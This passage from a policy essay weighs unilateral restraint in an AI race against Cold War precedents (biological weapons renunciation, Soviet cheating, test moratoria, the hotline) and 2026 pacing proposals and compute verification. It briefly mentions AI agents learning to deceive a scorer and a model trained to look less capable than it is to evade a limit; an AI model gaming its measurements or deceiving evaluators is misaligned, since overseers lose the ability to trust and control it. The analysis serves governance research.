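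Katzke and Futerman instead argue that governments could restrain the pursuit of superintelligence without stopping most other work on AI. Medical research and consumer products might get more money and talent than during a race. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from other AI work, because the project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the civilian economy.

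If this worked, restraint would mean giving up much less. But Katzke and Futerman concede that the line would be harder to draw if developers could train such systems across many sites or with far less computing power. Some of the benefits may also require systems that the line would rule out. A system that finds drugs by searching through molecules poses little risk of taking over. A general system that can run a whole research programme by itself might cure more diseases, but the planning and independence that make it useful would also make it hard to control.

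## The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the secret Soviet programme

No country has yet tried unilateral restraint with advanced AI, but the United States once tried it with biological weapons. These weapons use living organisms or their toxins to kill or sicken people, animals and crops. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet government later signed a treaty banning them but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

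Biological weapons resemble AI in some ways that nuclear weapons don't. Work on them can kill people long before anyone uses them. Between 1951 and 1964, three workers at Fort Detrick, the main American laboratory, died of infections they caught there. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the first known death in the Soviet programme to 1937. Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute, caught plague without realising it, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. A contagious disease can also spread to places its makers never intended, including their own country.

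### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered the first full review of American chemical and biological weapons in more than 15 years. Advisers who wanted to end the biological programme doubted that the weapons would be much use in a war. Most infections take days to make people ill, so germs cannot stop an army that is already attacking. The wind determines where they spread, and an epidemic could reach allies or American troops. The United States could also use its nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack.

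Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added that giving up germ weapons would serve American interests. Germ weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, and by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep a biological capability.

Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs but limited biological work to defence, such as vaccines. The speechwriter William Safire recalled asking Nixon whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent too, and Nixon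 answering that "we'll nuke 'em" if anybody used germs on the United States.

The weapons were not technical failures. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, notes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition. The weapons were of doubtful military value mainly to a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

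### A treaty without inspections

Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch had wanted to set aside.

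The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years later.

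Because the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons, it could accept a promise it had no way to check. Even a treaty that Moscow broke might discourage other countries from starting their own programmes.

### How the Soviet programme grew

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet programme had begun in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making so little progress that the military considered closing it. According to Zilinskas, it stagnated because most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary and because Soviet biology was weak. The state had weakened biology by enforcing the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing modern genetics until 1964.

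Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering. He argued that the Americans would use it to make new weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. He reportedly told colleagues that the party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the new programme. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had long directed the old programme.

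A secret decree of 1971 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of medical and industrial research. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

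On this account, much of the pressure for the programme came from Soviet scientists who wanted money and generals who wanted new weapons. American policy could do little about either. But the evidence about motives is thin, because the Soviet documents from the time of the decision are still secret and the scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to know the leadership's reasons.

The earlier American programme had also helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. Soviet scientists learned how to spread germs through the air from books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the wartime American programme. They learned about biological bombs from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published. A country that develops a dangerous technology to stay ahead may also help its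 rival develop it, as American AI companies do when Chinese developers distil their models.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told every scientist in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always suppose that the work had moved to universities and private companies, because a tour of the old laboratories could not rule that out.

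The American government had helped create this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

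Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He adds that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never refer to it, though papers written 15 years after the decision might not mention it even if it had played a part. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas write that the deception may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The two judgements are compatible, because officials who had already decided to cheat could have made more anthrax in response to a false report.

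It is unclear how sincerely Soviet leaders believed that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence would have seen enough raw evidence to know it had ended, but may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence had often exaggerated American strength to help generals win money for weapons. Many people lower down probably did believe that they were keeping up with the Americans. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that fear of the United States catching up led Soviet biologists to put performance ahead of safety, although the American programme had already ended.

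### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In the spring of 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Research on AI races now cites the case, sometimes with errors. Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the outbreak to April 1982 and say that it killed more than 100 people.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the anthrax escape to Monday, 2 April 1979, and documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from interviews with families, gravestones, autopsy notes and a government list of 68 dead whose relatives were due compensation. They removed three people from the list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. The resulting list seems to include most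 or all of the deaths.

The team then worked out where the bacteria had come from:

1. They mapped where the victims had been during the day in the first week of April. Most had been in a strip about four kilometres long that began at a military microbiology facility called Compound 19.
2. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
3. Weather records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, and very rarely during the rest of the month.
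4. Five of the victims were reservists who lived and worked elsewhere. Their classes next to Compound 19 had started on 2 April, so they could not have breathed in the bacteria there any earlier that week.

Contaminated meat would not have made people ill in a narrow strip downwind of a weapons laboratory. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the laboratory released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, the hardy dormant form of the bacterium.

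Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate seems much too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2% of workers caught anthrax. Even if everyone in Sverdlovsk had faced the same risk, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow plume would not have reached everyone.

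Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended when the last people to inhale the spores had died or recovered. Smallpox does, and it escaped from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. The wind carried the virus to a research ship, and a scientist aboard took the infection back to port. Zilinskas dates this to 1972 and counts five deaths, while other accounts put it in 1971 with three. Health officials contained the smallpox outbreak by quarantining the town and vaccinating its people. An influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 and 1978 probably also came from laboratory research, though nobody has shown that the research was for weapons.

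After the deaths at Sverdlovsk, Soviet leaders closed the production plant but moved its work to Kazakhstan. This fits Tan's prediction that even a serious accident will not end a race. But Soviet officials could hide their accident from the public and from most of their own colleagues, whereas Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it.

### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

American intelligence agencies suspected a leak at Sverdlovsk by 1980 but could not prove it. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson was sceptical when he first reviewed the evidence, which came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's team could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

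The best information about Biopreparat came from people who had worked for it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew about the programme while he was denying that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes internal records of Soviet officials deciding to continue the concealment even after Pasechnik defected.

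In 1992, under American pressure, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that the work had continued into that year. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, and in May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". When Russia promised in September to comply with the treaty, an American spokesman said that Washington had known of the violation "for many years" (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*).

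Doubts remained after the admission. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It also agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits had broken down by 1996. Yeltsin kept the officials who had run the old programme. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could tell whether the work had stopped.

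### What restraint cost the United States

The Soviet Union cheated on a very large scale, yet it gained no visible power over the United States. Leitenberg found that its biological weapons could not reach the American mainland except for Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, and the stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains without the genetic changes that Ovchinnikov had promised. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

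These weapons could still have done terrible harm. Zilinskas describes possible plans to spread smallpox or plague among the survivors of a nuclear war, or to make the defenders of ports and airfields too ill to fight. NATO was poorly prepared for either kind of attack. But an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, masks and early warning might have, and Nixon's order allowed research on all three. Any deterrence came from American nuclear weapons, which Nixon had kept.

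Secrecy also limited what the Soviet Union could do with its arsenal. To threaten another country with biological weapons, it would have had to reveal that it had them and was breaking the treaty. It never used them to demand anything from the United States.

The formula for the Cold War choice shows why giving up biological weapons, which took very little away from the United States, was so much easier than giving up nuclear ones would have been. Suppose, for illustration, that renunciation raised the chance of Soviet domination by 0.1 percentage points, and that domination was worth half as much as freedom. Then renunciation was the better choice if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 points. In the first example for nuclear weapons, with domination again worth half, disarmament would have had to lower the chance of war by about 20 points. Nobody knows whether ending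 the American biological programme lowered the chance of catastrophe by even 0.05 points, since most accidents would have fallen far short of one.

The Soviet risk remained after the renunciation. The Soviet laboratories were growing, and a contagious agent that escaped from one of them could have reached America whether or not Fort Detrick was still making weapons. The United States had at least removed its own laboratories as a source of such accidents. Continuing the American programme would have added a second source without removing the first. It probably would not have made the Soviet leaders stop either, since they expanded their programme while many of their officials thought they were competing with an active American one.

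### How far the case applies to AI

An advocate of racing can fairly use this history against anyone who expects China to follow an American pause out of goodwill. The Soviet Union did not follow the American example, and it later signed a treaty banning biological weapons and violated it for 17 years. Its laboratories were hard to distinguish from vaccine plants, and foreign governments learned how large the programme was only when insiders left. An agreement to slow AI would need much better ways to detect cheating, and it would also have to reassure the side that complies. American restraint was real, but many Soviet officials did not believe in it, and American intelligence had encouraged their disbelief.

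The case gives less support to the claim that restraint is cheap. Biological weapons earned no money, so companies lost no business when Nixon renounced them, and the government could order its own laboratories to close. Biologists went on developing drugs and vaccines. AI companies, by contrast, would be giving up products that customers want.

Cheating on an AI agreement might also bring advantages that the secret Soviet biological weapons programme did not. A state that secretly built a more capable system could use it for research or cyberattacks without revealing that it existed. The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons undetected for 14 years and came no closer to disarming its rival. A few months of undetected work on AI could matter more if each system helps to build the next.

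The United States also still had its nuclear deterrent when the Soviet Union broke its promise, because biological weapons could not disable American missiles. If Fearon and others are right that AI will not defeat nuclear deterrence, the United States could also survive a good deal of Chinese cheating on an AI agreement. A state that expected AI to neutralise its nuclear forces could not take the same chance on an unverified promise.

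## The missile gap, the test moratorium and the hotline, with their counterparts of 2026

The ban on biological weapons gave the United States almost no way to catch a Soviet violation. Nuclear weapons were easier to observe. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States learned to count Soviet missiles from space. In the same period, the two governments stopped testing for almost three years, banned the kinds of test they could detect, and set up a direct line between their capitals. Little of this depended on how a bomb works. By the end of 2026, researchers were estimating Chinese computing capacity from the outside, AI companies were proposing limits on their own progress, and Washington and Beijing had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

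### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev boasted that his country was producing missiles like sausages, and in 1959 he spoke of a factory that had made 250 in a year. American intelligence agencies could not check these claims. Their U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and flights over it ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes. The agencies therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build and deploy if its leaders wanted them.

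In the National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, the agencies could not agree on a forecast:

| Agency | Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its forecast of Soviet missile numbers was the highest. The lowest forecasts came from the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

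The same month, an American satellite in a secret programme called Corona returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. Because the Soviet missile was so big that it had to travel by rail, analysts could search along the railway lines. In September 1961 they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was smaller still, since the only finished base, at Plesetsk in the north, had four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, and more on submarines.

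Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile because their first was too clumsy to deploy in large numbers. Nobody could have inferred that decision from the capacity of Soviet factories. Even the U.S. Army and Navy had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

The mistake had lasting effects. Kennedy sped up missile production early in 1961, before the new estimate, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because Washington had announced, in October 1961, how far behind the Soviet Union was. In the later 1960s American forecasters made the opposite mistake, repeatedly predicting fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

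### Counting data centres

The racing argument also depends on an estimate of the rival's strength, because its third premise is that American restraint would probably give China the lead. Data centres are the closest counterpart to missile silos. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. It estimated that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for each unit of energy. Epoch AI does not attribute the gap to a shortage of electricity, which China has in abundance.

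Satellites can show when a building goes up, how much cooling equipment stands beside it and how large its power supply is. From these an analyst can estimate the most power that the chips inside could draw. Computing capacity is roughly

power × work done per watt × share of the time the chips are busy

and only the first term is visible from above. A 300-megawatt site with chips that do a third as much per watt has the same capacity as a 100-megawatt site with the better ones. The analyst has to find out which chips are inside from sales records, company statements or spies. A half-empty hall looks much like a full one.

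A figure for one site also does not measure China's total computing power, because Chinese companies have other data centres and have rented computing power abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the American chip rules of November 2026 cover overseas data centres because of this renting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads much of the American diplomacy with China on AI, said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy because they were trying to develop their own, and guessed that the Chinese chips were "many years behind".

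Capacity is also an imperfect guide to what China can build. A ratio of 7% means that the American site is about 14 times as large, yet Chinese models trail the American leaders by only months. Distillation, rented chips and better training methods may each help explain why the lag is so short. Photographs cannot reveal those methods or stolen weights.

Counting data centres can put a rough ceiling on how much larger China's next models could be, and how quickly. On Epoch AI's figures, that ceiling is low enough to make a sudden Chinese leap by scale alone unlikely, but a leap that needs few chips is still possible. The forecasts of 1960 are also a reason to consider who makes the estimates. An American AI company that sees a close race has as much to gain from the fear of it as the Air Force had. In AI, though, unlike with missiles, outsiders can at least test the rival's published models.

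### The test moratorium

Fallout from Castle Bravo and other tests had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world by the late 1950s. In March 1958, just after finishing a long series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned for that summer. In August, after experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to detect explosions, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same.

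American crews rushed to test before the deadline, setting off 37 explosions in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. After that, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years without a treaty or any inspections. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

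The negotiators in Geneva wanted to turn the pause into a permanent ban, and their main difficulty was detecting underground tests. In 1958, experts thought about 180 monitoring stations could identify explosions as small as 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Data from the Nevada tests then suggested that small underground explosions looked more like earthquakes than the experts had believed, and American officials raised the threshold to about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that firing a bomb in a huge underground cavity could reduce the shaking by a factor of up to 300. A later experiment found a factor of about 70.

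It was also unclear what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments in which a small amount of plutonium or uranium began to fission and released less energy than half a pound of TNT. The scientists considered these safety experiments, which the moratorium allowed, but a Soviet official who learned of them might have considered them nuclear tests.

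On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It set off more than 50 in about two months, including the largest ever, at 50 megatons. It had obviously been preparing for a long time, and American intelligence had not given Kennedy a clear warning. This was not strictly cheating, since Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was also free to resume testing, provided it gave notice. But Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should know enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

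American scientists resumed underground within two weeks, but took nearly eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. This delay matters for any pause. Suppose that a leader pauses on condition that its rival does too, and the rival cheats from the first day. Let L be the size of the lead in weeks, D the time it takes to detect the cheating and R the time it takes to restart. If both sides work at the same speed, the leader stays ahead as long as

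D + R < L

In 1961 an actual nuclear explosion could be detected almost immediately, but restarting tests took eight months. If the leader in AI were 26 weeks ahead and needed eight weeks to restart, it would have to notice a secret project within 18 weeks. Western governments took about 14 years to get a clear account of the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons.

### The ban on what could be detected

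In 1963 the negotiators could not agree on inspections to check for underground nuclear tests. The United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union had offered two or three, and Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would be spies. So the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris across a border. Once both sides had accepted this, the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

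Each government could check compliance with the treaty from outside the other's territory, because an explosion in the air produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. The treaty did nothing about the arms race, and the United States conducted more tests after it than before. But it greatly reduced fallout, and the superpowers kept to the main ban.

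To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised to go on testing underground, keep the weapons laboratories strong, improve detection and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. He was reducing D and R in the inequality above. These promises made the treaty acceptable to people who did not trust the Soviet Union, but they also ensured that it would do little to slow weapons development.

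An equivalent for AI would ban only what an outsider could detect, such as training above a certain scale or building unregistered data centres. It might still be worth having, but the most visible AI activity may not be the most dangerous, whereas atmospheric tests were the easiest nuclear tests to detect and did most of the harm. A company could use a registered data centre for risky research on a model that rewrites its own training code.

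### Anthropic's delay

AI companies have begun to pause on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause model training in July, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, while smaller experiments continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also put off the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before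 using each new model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. About 95% of the delay disappears because Anthropic's competitors did not stop, and its own researchers are still learning things that will make the January run better than a November one would have been.

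If the delay moves the frontier by only two or three days, as estimated, China can hardly gain much, while Anthropic's safety staff get six extra weeks. That counts against the idea that any unilateral restraint gives away the lead. But the delay achieves little and gives China little for the same reason, which is that it barely moves the frontier, so the estimate doesn't show that a longer or wider pause would also give China little.

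A test explosion announces the end of a moratorium. Nothing visible would happen if Anthropic started its run early. Of the three steps that Amodei proposed in September, the first is meant to deal with this:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
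2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and would need the government's support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has begun taking the first step on its own, and the American government has recommended something similar to the rest of the industry. In his second essay, Amodei adds that strict controls on chip exports should accompany the third step, and he sets out principles for a law that would include "speed limits" on self-improving AI.

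Amodei used to see little point in a pause because, he writes, the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks that one or two more years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This condition limits the first two steps to the length of the American lead, which is only months. To get the time he wants, he needs either a longer lead, which is the purpose of the export controls, or an agreement with China.

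These two aims conflict to some extent. Beijing has as little reason to sign an agreement meant to keep it behind as the Soviet Union had to accept the Baruch Plan. But the Soviet Union signed the 1963 treaty while it was well behind in nuclear weapons. That treaty put the same limits on both sides and did not require the weaker one to reveal anything.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

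On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

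This proposal comes closer than Anthropic's delay to what the forecasters mean by pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. For that, somebody has to measure the level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

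(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that assigns probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2 to two successive words has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little computation to measure and has fallen steadily as models have grown.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but had three objections:

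- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how well they plan or use tools.
- It is easy to game. A company could, for example, train a model in a way that makes its predictions look worse without making it less able.
- A limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its predictions.

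The last of these is the most serious, because reinforcement learning is probably where agents learn habits such as deceiving a scorer. A limit that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning might make models more dangerous at any given perplexity. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had made the related point that governments were basing laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

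Arms control had the same problem. In 1972, the first agreement on strategic missiles limited launchers because satellites could see them. It did not limit warheads, so both superpowers put several on each missile, and their arsenals grew.

Disputes about measurement can also do harm when nobody is cheating. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the yield Y of an explosion from its magnitude m with a formula like

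m = a + 0.75 log Y

where a depends on the rock. Shock waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lost less of their strength on the way than waves from Nevada, which made a about 0.35 higher. An analyst who applied the Nevada figure to Kazakhstan would have overestimated Soviet yields nearly threefold, and in the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after the signing.

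OpenAI and Anthropic have begun this kind of joint calibration by comparing figures. A limit could work between countries only if Chinese developers took part. Outsiders can test many Chinese models because their developers publish them, but the limit is meant for the strongest models, which companies often keep private.

### Whether anyone can verify a limit on software

Sceptics argue that limits on software are much harder to verify than limits on bombs. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a missile needs a silo or a submarine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A forbidden training run uses the same chips and draws the same power as a permitted one. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that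 it had halved about every eight months. If this continues, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 4,400 in three years, and inspectors who look only for giant sites will miss it.

The usual reply is to monitor advanced chips, which are much harder to make than software is to copy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could in principle record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later where it is. If a chip responds to a coded signal within ten milliseconds, it cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the computer that sent the signal, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back.

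Knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check this without a constant watch:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each fingerprint.
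4. They repeat a small part of the recorded run. If the result does not match the fingerprint, the record is false.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a secret project uses a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of the chips in the project, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of catching it. With 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%.

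This is a good answer to the objection that training is invisible, but only for chips the inspectors know about. Smuggled chips would escape them, and Huawei's chips never pass through a factory the United States can watch. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and the register missed 1%, the missing 200,000 would be enough for a very large project. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, a register started today would become more complete as new ones replaced the old, but a hidden stock could remain useful for years.

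The scheme also suits training better than other kinds of work. Amodei's main worry is AI research done by AI. To enforce a limit on it, inspectors would have to distinguish a thousand agents improving a model from a thousand agents writing ordinary software. They could ask for samples of the agents' work, but American and Chinese companies would be reluctant to share them. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would be spies, and that fear is at least as reasonable when they could steal what they inspect by copying it.

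The sceptics are probably right about limits on what a model can do, but too pessimistic about limits on the largest training runs, at least while those runs need tens of thousands of chips. A treaty could start with the large runs, as the 1963 test ban started with tests in the atmosphere. It would weaken each year as training methods improved, unless governments kept lowering the size at which a run is covered.

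### The hotline

A hotline requires much less trust than an arms limit, because neither side gives anything up. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes broadcast their messages on the radio because it was quicker.

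In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It connected a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephones of legend. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, aircraft from the American fleet took off towards it as Soviet ships watched. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. The message worked because it explained something that the Soviet Union could already see and might have misread.

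The original hotline agreement said only that the line was for emergencies. In 1971 the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion and about unidentified objects on their warning systems, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. By then they had eight years' experience of the line, and both knew what kind of event they feared.

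### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments announced an AI agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, prints their statements. The White House said that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" each time. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but *Urgent* (2026), a short report by China's official news agency, Xinhua, also has "AI" throughout.

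The meaning of "incident" matters more than the choice of name, but the White House did not define it, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

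The American government was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This need not prevent a hotline from working, since the 1963 hotline created no international authority either.

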